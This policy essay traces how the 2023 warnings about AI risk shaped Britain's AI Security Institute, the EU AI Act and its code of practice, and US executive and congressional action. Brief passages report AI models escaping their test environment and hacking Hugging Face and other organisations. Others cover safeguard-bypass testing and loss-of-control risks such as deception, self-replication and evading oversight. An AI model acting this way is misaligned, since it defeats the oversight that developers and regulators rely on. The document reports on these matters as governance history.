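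In the press release *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, UK ministers gave their reasons for the taskforce without mentioning the letter or extinction. They planned to spend the money on infrastructure for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT, and on buying AI for public services. They expected the first pilots within six months. They wanted "sovereign" national capability, and cited research suggesting that wide use of these models could triple national productivity growth.

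The government also promised safety, and hoped Britain would become a "global standard bearer" for it. But Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, presented safety mainly as a way to get people to use AI, saying that safe and reliable systems would give businesses and the public the trust they needed to adopt it.

The plan was also older than GPT-4. In *The UK Large Language Models opportunity* (2022), the AI Council urged the government to build a national language model, warning that it otherwise risked "handing the keys" of an important technology to overseas companies. The council listed dangers including biased answers, disinformation and new kinds of cyberattack, and treated some of them as further reasons for Britain to own a model. It did not mention extinction or loss of control. Adrian Joseph, a council member, said that without national investment Britain could lose out to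 the large technology companies and possibly China, according to Tech Monitor.

Industrial strategy explains the original £100 million much better than the warnings do. The council's memo predates the decision by months and recommends something close to what ministers then announced. In *UK Government announces £100 million in funding for Foundation Model Taskforce*, posted on a forum for effective altruists the day after the announcement, even Pieters (2023), who might have liked to count the money as safety funding, thought the main motive was economic growth.

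### From growth to safety

A month later the emphasis had changed. On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Their joint statement, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (UK government, 2023), said they had discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", and that the taskforce would develop approaches to safety for other countries to draw on. The extinction statement came six days later, so it cannot have introduced Sunak to the idea, though the pause letter might have.

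All three executives signed the extinction statement the following week, days after warning the prime minister in private. An analyst who counted only public warnings would credit the statement with a change that had already begun.

Sunak gives more weight to the meeting. He told The New York Times, for *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), that the executives had described AI's abilities as accelerating, which would affect national security, employment and the work of the state, and that the speed had surprised even them. This is a politician's memory three years after the event, though it is consistent with the joint statement from that day. His account is closer to news of AI progress than to a warning of extinction, but the executives believed both that AI was advancing quickly and that it posed a risk of extinction.

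The summit is the step that the extinction statement most plausibly influenced. When Sunak's government announced it in *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, it noted near the top that dozens of experts had warned "last week" that AI could endanger humanity as pandemics or nuclear weapons might. But ministers who had already decided to hold a summit would also have wanted to quote that warning. Suppose, with invented figures, that the government had a 90% chance of citing the statement if the statement prompted the summit, and a 60% chance if it did not. The citation would then multiply the odds that the statement prompted the summit by only 1.5.

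The statement probably affected how ministers presented the summit more than whether they held one. Eight days is very little time to come up with an international summit and arrange to announce it on a visit to the White House, and Sunak had already called AI safety an international matter on which Britain was "well placed to lead" at the May meeting.

The legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells wrote at the time that claims of an existential threat seemed to have "jolted" Sunak into action. The word fits the speed of the change. In April ministers were planning pilots in public services, and by early June they were calling for international talks on how to control frontier models. But Sanchez-Graells was judging from outside, and the change would have looked the same to him if the executives' private briefing had prompted it.

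### The advisers

The people Sunak chose help explain why a taskforce for building models became one for testing them. Matt Clifford, who chaired the government's research agency ARIA, advised on the taskforce from April. In early June he said in a television interview that within two years AI could pose threats capable of killing many people. He had also co-founded Entrepreneur First, an investor in start-ups. *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), from the campaign group The Citizens, objected that Hassabis and another DeepMind co-founder had put money into Entrepreneur First. Henry de Zoete, Sunak's adviser on AI, led the work on the summit and on setting up the institute, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*.

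Hogarth is the clearest link between a public warning and the institution. In April 2023, as an investor in AI start-ups, he argued in a Financial Times essay that "God-like AI" could escape human control and make the human race obsolete or destroy it (summarised by Longreads in *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI*, 2023). He wanted companies to slow down, put more money into alignment research and accept some government oversight. Two months later he was in charge of the taskforce.

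Sunak may have picked Hogarth because of the essay. He may instead have picked him for his standing in British technology, which didn't depend on the essay and which Sunak praised in the announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Or Sunak may have decided on safety at the May meeting and then looked for a chair who agreed. The dates fit all three explanations. The choice mattered in any case, because a chair from a British software company might well have spent the £100 million on a British model.

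Some of the taskforce's experts came from the network that donors had funded since 2015. Byline Times (2023) reported that Paul Christiano, who joined the taskforce, had worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy when it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Holden Karnofsky, who had run Open Philanthropy, was by then advising Christiano's research centre, one of the government's partners for the summit. The newspaper treated these ties as a conflict of interest. They also help explain how the government found specialists so quickly, which means that eight years of grants contributed to the institute, along with the publicity of spring 2023.

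### Britain's search for a role

Britain's diplomatic position may explain why it called a summit. The warnings of 2023 and the release of GPT-4 don't explain why Britain in particular did so, since every government heard the warnings and could try the model. In the June announcement, ministers said that leaving the European Union let Britain act "more quickly and agilely", ranked the country third in AI behind the United States and China, and pointed to new London offices for OpenAI and Anthropic. The law firm Hogan Lovells titled its note on the summit *The UK's bid to be at the centre of a global AI regulatory framework*. The EU was already negotiating a broad AI law, on which Britain no longer had a vote, but no country yet led on catastrophic risk.

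Sunak had a diplomatic reason to hold some sort of AI summit, but public and private warnings seem to be why it was about safety. A summit about AI and productivity would have served British industry just as well.

At Bletchley, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that recognised a potential for catastrophic harm from the most capable models. But the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* describes "a very polite but fundamental disagreement" between guests who feared extinction, such as Stuart Russell, and others who did not share that analysis.

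*Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the institute's founding paper, called some of the risks "contentious and polarising" and quoted the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked at Bletchley during the war: "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." Good wrote this in a 1965 article about a machine that could design better machines, which he thought might be the last invention people needed to make. Officials evidently knew the argument for existential risk and had read some work on it that was much older than the open letters.

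The institute took over the taskforce's work and kept Hogarth as chair, the IET reported in *UK and US launch AI safety institutes*. Ministers had set aside the £100 million before most of the spring 2023 warnings appeared, so the main effect of those warnings on British spending was to change what the money was for.

### Money and staff by 2026

The AI Security Institute, as it is now called, says its budget is £66 million a year. That is about $88 million, or 40 times the yearly value of the 2015 grant competition. The New York Times puts the government's total backing at £360 million. That total probably includes money for future years, because at £66 million a year the institute and the taskforce before it would have spent only about £200 million by May 2026.

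HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, published in October 2026, lists an additional £120 million for the institute, nearly two years of its budget, but doesn't say what period the money covers. *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, in Hürriyet Daily News, links the increase to fears about cyberattacks and to security incidents while OpenAI and Anthropic were testing models. Those events explain the new money better than letters from 2023 do, though the earlier decisions had given ministers an organisation that could use it.

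The institute's staff has also grown. The 2025 headcount of the safety field listed 75 people there. A year later the institute reported more than 100 technical staff, plus others in policy and operations. The New York Times counted roughly 100 employees in total, perhaps leaving out the policy and operations staff. The institute was still recruiting in August 2026, and its advertisement for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* described it as the largest and best-funded team of its kind in the world.

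Pay makes hiring difficult. Salaries below the senior leadership go no higher than £145,000, and some staff turned down packages worth millions at AI companies. Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, also gave up potential gains by selling his stake when he joined the government. The company was then worth about $4 billion, and by May 2026 it was heading for a valuation of $900 billion.

Jade Leung, who became the institute's chief technology officer, had led OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind. Both would probably have done safety work elsewhere, so not every post is a net gain. But the institute may have changed what such people do. In *Reflections on AISI*, a researcher who left DeepMind recalls expecting to set aside technical research to advise policymakers.

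### The change of name

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) said the new name reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He set up a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office. Other parts of his department would handle bias and freedom of speech.

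The AI Now Institute, in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, saw a turn towards defence and the security services. In a statement reported by Sims, Hogarth said that the focus had been on security "from the start". He has an interest in claiming continuity, but the UK institute's research supports him. In 2026 it was still studying whether models behave as their makers intend, how to control those that do not, and whether a model could copy itself or evade oversight. The government would have had little reason to fund this work if it had stopped worrying about loss of control.

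In his letter, Kyle also cited the International AI Safety Report to explain why risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from criminals. Bengio, who leads the report, had signed both warnings in 2023, and Sunak's government chose him to write it at the time of the Bletchley summit. Two years later, under a different party, ministers were still using arguments from someone who had signed the warnings.

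### Survival without powers

The institute has outlasted two prime ministers. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Keir Starmer made Leung his AI adviser while she was still the institute's chief technology officer, and his successor, Andy Burnham, praised her work when she became vice-chair. De Zoete, who had set up the institute for a Conservative prime minister, was its director under a Labour one by September 2026. In August 2026, Burnham's office put Ollie Ilott, an earlier director, in charge of a new AI Taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

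The American equivalent, which the Biden administration announced in the same week of 2023, has done worse. It expected about $10 million in 2026. By November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The same burst of attention left Britain with a strong institution and the United States with a weak one, a difference that probably owes more to Britain's early money, its recruits and the support of successive governments than to anything in the letters.

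Britain's AI Security Institute tests models, often before companies release them. Its staff try to bypass a model's safeguards and share the results with the developer. In 2026 they bypassed the safeguards on a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours. They also measured how quickly models could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled person 20 hours. Xander Davies, who leads this team, says companies respond by strengthening their systems. The pause letter had asked for certification, but the institute says explicitly that its tests are not "government safety certificates".

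The institute cannot block a release or demand information about how a company trained a model. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. But when an MP asked in July 2025 about giving the institute statutory powers, Clark (2025), a technology minister, replied in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. Narayan (2026) gave much the same answer in *Artificial Intelligence* the following April, and described the institute's role as building evidence for government decisions. In October 2026, as calls for regulation grew, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose.

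The institute has no legal powers, so it depends on the goodwill of companies and the US government. It was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test its Mythos model in April 2026, and it published findings six days after the company announced the model. In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had also seen another Anthropic model, Fable, before release. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a member of the House replied that President Trump had since given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to cut off access to both models for everyone who was not an American citizen.

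The government has meanwhile returned to the taskforce's original aim of building sovereign AI, with more money. In the same debate, the minister said the government was investing £1.6 billion in this through a fund for British companies and a plan for hardware. That is more than four times the institute's total backing, so the turn towards safety in 2023 did not stop Britain from funding its own AI.

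## The European Union's AI Act

Britain's institute has no legal powers, whereas the European Union's AI Act lets officials fine the developers of powerful AI models. The Act is also easier to study, because three EU institutions published their versions. The European Commission proposed the law. The Council, which represents national governments, and the elected Parliament then each took a position on the proposal and negotiated a joint text, which was the fourth version. Two versions came before the warnings of spring 2023 and two came after, so comparing them shows which rules had already been drafted when the warnings appeared.

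| Text | Date | Rules for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal | 21 April 2021 | None |
| Council's position | 6 December 2022 | Some of the requirements for high-risk AI, after further study |
| Parliament's amendments | 14 June 2023 | Duties for every developer of a "foundation model" |
| Final Act | Agreed 8 December 2023, in force 1 August 2024 | Basic duties for all general-purpose models, and extra ones for models with "systemic risk" |

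Mazzini (2025), in *EU AI Act*, a set of slides, gives these dates. He led the drafting at the Commission and has since left.

### From uses to models

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by its use. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities. Developers could sell AI for other sensitive purposes, such as choosing between job applicants, only if they met requirements on testing and documentation. Chatbots would have to identify themselves as machines, and most other software would face no new rules. A language model that can write poems or screen job applications didn't fit any of these categories until somebody put it to a particular use.

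The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* opens with the economic and social benefits of AI, and justifies the rules by the need to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. It doesn't mention extinction. The memorandum came out six years after the open letter of 2015 and nearly seven years after Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but the first wave of warnings had no visible effect on the proposal.

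The Council adopted its position six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, too soon for governments to have written it in response, yet they had already added provisions on general-purpose AI. According to *Council of EU* (2022), the Council's press release from that day, some of the requirements for high-risk AI would also apply to general-purpose systems that other companies might build into high-risk products. These requirements would apply only after the Commission had consulted, assessed the impact and adopted a further act setting out the details.

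Parliament went much further. Its amendments, which EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, prints beside the Commission's text, added an Article 28b for foundation models. Developers would have to:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, with the help of independent experts;
- check their training data for bias;
- test the model throughout its development;
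- document the model, save energy and register it in an EU database.

Developers of models that generate text or images would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on.

Article 28b would have required models to have appropriate levels of "corrigibility". Researchers at MIRI introduced this word to AI safety in the mid-2010s to describe a system that does not resist when people try to correct it or switch it off. The word is unusual in a law, which suggests that somebody who knew the safety literature helped with the draft. But Parliament did not define it, and it can also just mean that faults are fixable. The negotiators dropped it from the final Act.

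Parliament said it wanted "a fair sharing of responsibilities" between developers of foundation models and the companies that build products on them, because those companies cannot control how the models are made and are usually the weaker party. It also cited "significant uncertainty" about how foundation models would evolve, but again did not mention extinction.

### Systemic risk and the computing threshold

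The final Act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose models. According to Mazzini's slides, every developer must document its model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and provide a detailed summary of its training content. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) calls the rules for general-purpose AI a shift from reactive to proactive governance.

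*Regulatory Markets* (2023), a paper later revised to cover the final Act, quotes the Act's definition of systemic risk. The term means a risk of "significant impact" on the EU, either from a model's wide reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, which can spread "at scale across the value chain". The definition covers more than catastrophic risk. It would include a model that helped someone make a biological weapon, and might also include one that spread false stories before an election. EU lawmakers had already used the phrase "systemic risk" in the Digital Services Act of 2022 for dangers from very large online platforms, so they did not borrow it from the warnings about AI.

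The extra duties apply to models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. Since capability is hard to measure, the law presumes that a model qualifies if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications of numbers) to train it. A common rule of thumb gives the amount of computing:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of words it trains on. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the threshold. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold.

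A developer above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing such a risk. This power to designate may become more important, because developers can now also improve a model by giving it more computing time to answer a question. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that regulators can't rely on a general sense of which models matter if training size stops being a good guide.

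Neither the Council's 2022 text nor Parliament's amendments had a computing threshold. Researchers worried about frontier models had been proposing such thresholds, and the American executive order of October 2023 included one. Less than six weeks later, the EU's negotiators agreed on a threshold one-tenth as high.

### What the lawmakers cited

Twelve members of Parliament working on the Act responded to the pause letter within four weeks, in *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023). They included both co-rapporteurs, who steer a bill through Parliament, and their parties ranged from the Greens to the conservative right. They shared some of the letter's concerns but disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements". They promised rules "specifically tailored to foundation models" and called for a global summit on AI, seven weeks before Rishi Sunak announced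 one.

The members who cited the pause letter were the people writing the law. Max Tegmark, whose institute published the letter, told reporters that a key goal had been to "mainstream the conversation about policymaking and regulation", as China Daily (2023) reported, and the letter seems to have done so in Brussels. But before mentioning the letter, the members gave another reason, that public access to powerful AI and a year of rapid improvement in it had "prompted us to pause and reflect on our work".

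The order of events also limits what the 2023 warnings could have caused. On 14 March, eight days before the pause letter, the news site Euractiv reported that the co-rapporteurs had circulated draft obligations for general-purpose AI. The letter may have made members more determined or the obligations stricter, but it did not give them the idea. Parliament's committees approved the foundation-model duties on 11 May, 19 days before the extinction statement, so the statement could not have affected the committees' text.

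Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, quoted the extinction statement in full in her annual address to Parliament on 13 September (von der Leyen, 2023, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). She attributed it to hundreds of leading developers, academics and experts and told members not to underestimate "the very real threats". Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who think talk of existential risk distorts policy, treat her quotation as a sign that the catastrophic story is already shaping decisions.

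The speech is poor evidence of the drafters' reasons, though, because the Commission had written its proposal more than two years earlier and Parliament had voted in June. Von der Leyen could still have influenced the final negotiations. Mangin, reporting for Agence Europe, notes that she urged negotiators to adopt the rules as soon as possible, with their next meeting due on 2 October. But she did not connect extinction to any particular clause. She called the Act "pro-innovation" and, in the same address, offered AI companies access to Europe's supercomputers, which she would probably have been less keen to do if her main fear had been that AI would end humanity.

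The wording of the law is better evidence. EU laws begin with recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain the rules and help courts interpret them but impose no duties themselves. The European Commission's *Recital 110* covers systemic risks. It lists major accidents and false content, then dangers that "international approaches" have identified, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The same ten words are in the declaration that governments signed at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023. Most of the other dangers attributed to international approaches are described in almost identical words in a code of conduct that the G7 countries had issued two days earlier, including the closing passages on models that copy themselves and on a chain reaction that could affect an entire city.

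So the drafters took their language on loss of control from two diplomatic texts that were about five weeks old when they reached agreement. By the standards of process tracing, this is close to conclusive evidence of where the words came from. It also links the Act to public and private warnings about AI, because Britain probably made its summit about safety in response to them. It doesn't prove that anyone voted for the duties because they feared losing control of AI. Copying an agreed list into a recital is an easy concession, and this list also includes bias, disinformation and privacy.

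Mazzini blames the warnings in part. He told the Swiss newspaper Neue Zürcher Zeitung in September 2025 that ChatGPT had created "enormous time pressure" and fuelled "apocalyptic scenarios". Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, which reports the interview, lists the pause letter and von der Leyen's speech as parts of that atmosphere. Erixon's *Should the EU Pause its AI Act?* summarises the same interview as being about ChatGPT alone. Mazzini was an insider, but he dislikes the late additions to his draft, which gives him a reason to call them the product of panic. As another cause, he mentions that everyone wanted to pass a law before the Commission's and Parliament's terms ended in 2024.

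### ChatGPT and earlier advocacy

ChatGPT explains most of the change between the Council's text and Parliament's. It reached a huge number of people within weeks, and voters and journalists began asking what the new law would do about it, but the Commission's draft hardly covered it. A couple of weeks after the pause letter, the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung introduced its event *Is halting AI development the right aim for Europe's AI policy?* by saying that ChatGPT had turned Europe's efforts "on its head". Haber (2024) wrote in *I advised the EU on its landmark AI Act* that ChatGPT almost derailed the law.

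However, the Council's text shows that some governments wanted to cover general-purpose AI before ChatGPT existed. The Future of Life Institute had been lobbying EU officials for this since 2021. Its staff were worried about catastrophe, but they lobbied through ordinary position papers and meetings, which hardly anyone outside Brussels noticed. If the lobbying worked, concern about AI risk influenced the law without help from public warnings.

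People who thought the warnings overblown wanted similar rules. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute published a brief in which more than 50 experts and organisations urged the EU not to exempt general-purpose AI from the Act. One of them was Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had criticised the pause letter for distracting from present harms. The group argued that if the law regulated only the final product, the largest companies could pass the responsibility to their customers. Parliament gave a similar reason for its rules on general-purpose AI, and could therefore have found support for them even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

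### Opposition from companies and governments

Companies, including some whose leaders had signed the warnings, tried to narrow the rules. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had told EU officials in 2022 that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself. Stability AI, whose chief executive had signed the pause letter, proposed amendments that would have excluded less versatile models and protected people who share models freely, in *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act*.

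The most serious opposition came from governments. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper that rejected binding rules for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". France had a promising young developer in Mistral, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (王, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, uses process tracing and concludes that smaller European firms influenced the rules more than the multinationals did, because they shared the EU's desire for technological independence.

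As a compromise, the negotiators kept binding duties but let companies demonstrate compliance by following a code of practice that outside experts would write later. They also limited the costliest duties to the largest models. In December 2023 there were very few of these, and nearly all were American. This two-tier system can therefore be read as a safety measure aimed at the most dangerous models or as a way to protect European start-ups. It was probably both, and supporters of either aim could vote for it.

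The pause letter may also have had its greatest effect here. Three of the EU's largest countries wanted the duties removed, and Parliament's negotiators refused. The lead negotiators, co-rapporteurs Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, had promised rules for foundation models in April. Because they made that promise in a public reply to such a well-known letter, they would have found it awkward to agree to a law without those rules.

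### Loss of control in the code of practice

The European Commission published the finished code in July 2025. Four working groups had drafted it, according to the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both 2023 warnings, chaired one of the groups that dealt with systemic risk.

Under the safety chapter, companies that sign the code must always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code describes loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, change or shut down a model. It lists deception, self-replication and power-seeking among the possible sources, all behaviours that Bostrom's book and its successors had warned about. Companies must also decide in advance how much of each risk is acceptable, test their models against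 those limits and report the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them.

The drafters treated some other risks in the Act differently. In the draft of March 2025, companies had to assess loss of control but could choose whether to assess some risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Benifei and other lawmakers who had negotiated the Act objected that this rewrote what they had agreed. Marietje Schaake, one of the experts drafting the code, told Fortune (2025) that she looked forward to working on the wording with everyone involved. The final code kept the distinction. Company lobbying may partly explain this, since developers wanted a short list of mandatory assessments, and tests for weapons knowledge are easier to define than tests for damage to democracy. However, the drafters still had to decide to include loss of control on that list.

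Recital 110 made that decision easier by giving the code's drafters an official reason to include loss of control. The negotiators had given up little by copying the Bletchley phrase into the law, but the drafters turned those few words, which had no binding force, into a set of tests and reports. The code is voluntary, so a company can refuse to sign, as Meta did. It must then show the AI Office in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

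### What would be missing without the warnings

Most of the Act would exist even without public talk of AI risk. The bans and the rules for high-risk uses date from 2021, and the duties on documentation and copyright deal with ordinary commercial disputes. The Act would almost certainly still have included some rule for general-purpose AI, because the Council had already agreed to one, and ChatGPT's release would have led Parliament to strengthen it.

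The warnings' effect on the extra duties for the most capable models is harder to judge. Parliament had already voted for similar duties on all foundation models, for reasons that had little to do with catastrophe, so testing and risk assessment might well have become law without the warnings. But France, Germany and Italy nearly defeated the rules, so public alarm could have decided the outcome even if it strengthened the negotiators' resolve only slightly. A reasonable guess is that without the warnings the duties would still have passed, but in a weaker form and perhaps without a computing threshold.

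The provisions on loss of control are the most likely to have resulted from the warnings. Neither the Commission's proposal nor the Council's position included them, and Parliament's text had only one related word, which it did not define. They entered by way of a summit that the warnings helped to shape, and Bengio helped turn them into practical requirements. Without the warnings, the private advocacy that began in 2021 might still have achieved something similar, though probably later and in vaguer terms.

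### Delays and enforcement

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, as DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* sets out, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. In June 2026, to simplify the Act, Parliament adopted an "omnibus" of changes that postponed the rules for high-risk uses, most of which had been due that August. The new dates are December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels had only gained time.

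The EU postponed most of the original rules on hiring, credit and similar uses, but not the systemic-risk duties, which now apply. Those duties were added late and were the part of the Act most open to influence from the warnings. The delay to the other rules seems to have come from governments and businesses wanting to lower costs, and from late technical standards for high-risk systems, rather than from fear of catastrophe. Lawmakers had not lost interest in present harms, since the omnibus also banned AI systems that make child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026.

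Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office had few people to use these powers. Days before enforcement began, its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Britain's institute has about three times as many technical staff.

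In July, before the powers took effect, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The duties on evaluation and reporting are meant to catch this kind of incident. 高 reports that Benifei complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post and called for the AI Office to be more active.

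On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. It also asked those with systemic-risk models about their extra duties, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents some of the developers. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, promised to keep enforcing the rules, while critics in Europe said the work was slow and short of resources (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The newsletter comes from the Future of Life Institute, which is still lobbying in Brussels.

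## American rules from the 2023 executive order to the state laws

The United States has no federal law like the EU's AI Act. The consumer group Public Citizen's report *Generative Influence* (2026) quotes the 2023 extinction statement and says that, as of early 2026, Congress had "failed to regulate AI in any meaningful way". American rules on catastrophic risk have come instead from President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order, which his successor revoked, and from state laws in California and New York.

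### Catastrophic risk in Congress

There appears to be no published count of how often congressional hearings and bills have mentioned catastrophic or existential risk from AI since 2015. The closest study is *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), which uses a language model's classification of 684 federal documents on AI, all last active between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The documents include bills, executive orders and agency papers, but not hearings.

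| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of 684 | Documents that cover it in detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 49% | 73 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% | 48 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 13% | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 10 |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers skills that could cause mass harm, such as developing weapons, attacking computer networks or deceiving people. Officials and legislators mentioned it more often than discrimination, but covered the two in detail about equally often. They rarely mentioned the danger at the centre of Bostrom's book, an AI with goals of its own, and only ten documents in six years set out measures against it.

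These figures are probably too high. MIT, which ran the classification, warns that the language model tended to mark documents as covering risks they hardly discuss. The count also weights a bill that died in committee the same as a president's order. And because it pools six years, it can't show whether mentions rose after spring 2023.

To make a proper count, a researcher would list every AI hearing and bill since 2015 from Congress's own records, and check recent bills against running lists such as Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) and American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker*. Two people would read a sample and mark each reference to extinction, mass casualties or loss of control, noting whether it came from a member, a witness or a clause in a bill. If a program agreed with them closely enough, it could classify the rest.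 The results for each year would be:

share of hearings = AI hearings with a reference ÷ all AI hearings

share of bills = AI bills with a reference ÷ all AI bills

The number of AI bills in Congress and the number of witnesses at AI hearings have both grown a lot. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) found 173 pieces of legislation in the Congress of 2019–20 that dealt with AI or contained language about it, more than in any earlier Congress. According to Stanford HAI, the number of witnesses at AI hearings rose from 18 in 2022 to 131 in 2023, and was still 102 in 2025. If the same proportion of witnesses had talked about extinction in 2022 and 2023, the number doing so would still have risen about sevenfold.

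### What members of Congress said

Even a careful count of references to AI risk would score two 2023 Senate hearings alike, though Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, treated loss of control as a problem for government only at the second. In May, he read out Sam Altman's 2015 warning about the threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. In July, at a hearing with Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell as witnesses, he called for an agency that would also develop countermeasures against "autonomous, out-of-control scenarios", according to *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing*.

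Congress discussed catastrophe more often after that but passed nothing about it. The opening statement at a Senate Homeland Security Committee hearing in September 2023 acknowledged that members had paid less attention to "so-called catastrophic risks" than to other dangers from AI. Senators held a forum on doomsday scenarios that December, and the Washington Examiner's *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence* reported that the panellists were calmer than many AI experts had been in public. In 2024 a bipartisan group of four senators, led by the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, recommended studying how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks) was and how dangerous it would be. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes this as a sign of growing interest, while Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential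 risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) said the group had largely sidestepped the threat. Both descriptions are fair, because the senators took the danger seriously enough to recommend studying it but put off acting on it.

Fear of China may lead people to want American AI developers to hurry, while those who fear an uncontrollable machine want developers to slow down. At a House hearing on Chinese AI in June 2025, Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* of humanity's last survivors fighting an army of machines. He then warned that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI (U.S. Congress, 2025). Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that he was also drafting a bill to require that AGI share human values, and that a Republican colleague guessed the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members".

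*What Washington says about AGI*, a one-person review from January 2026, used language models to find and score public statements by members of Congress. It found about 20 members, out of 535, who took AGI seriously. Around a third of them worried only or mainly about losing a race with China. The review found no substantial statement on AI from 151 members.

By the summer of 2026, members of Congress were citing incidents as well as warnings. Rep. Casar's office wrote to the Speaker of the House to ask for hearings because OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models under test had hacked other organisations. On 3 September, before the warnings from Anthropic's former researchers, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. He cited the companies' own admissions that they might lose control of their models, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban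 on superintelligent AI* (2026).

### The 2023 executive order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. An executive order directs federal agencies and needs no vote in Congress, but the next president can revoke it. This one gave agencies about 150 tasks, according to *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024).

The part of the order aimed at catastrophe applied to "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general models that could seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. Its three examples of such threats were helping amateurs make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The order doesn't mention extinction, but the last example describes the danger that people who warn of extinction fear most.

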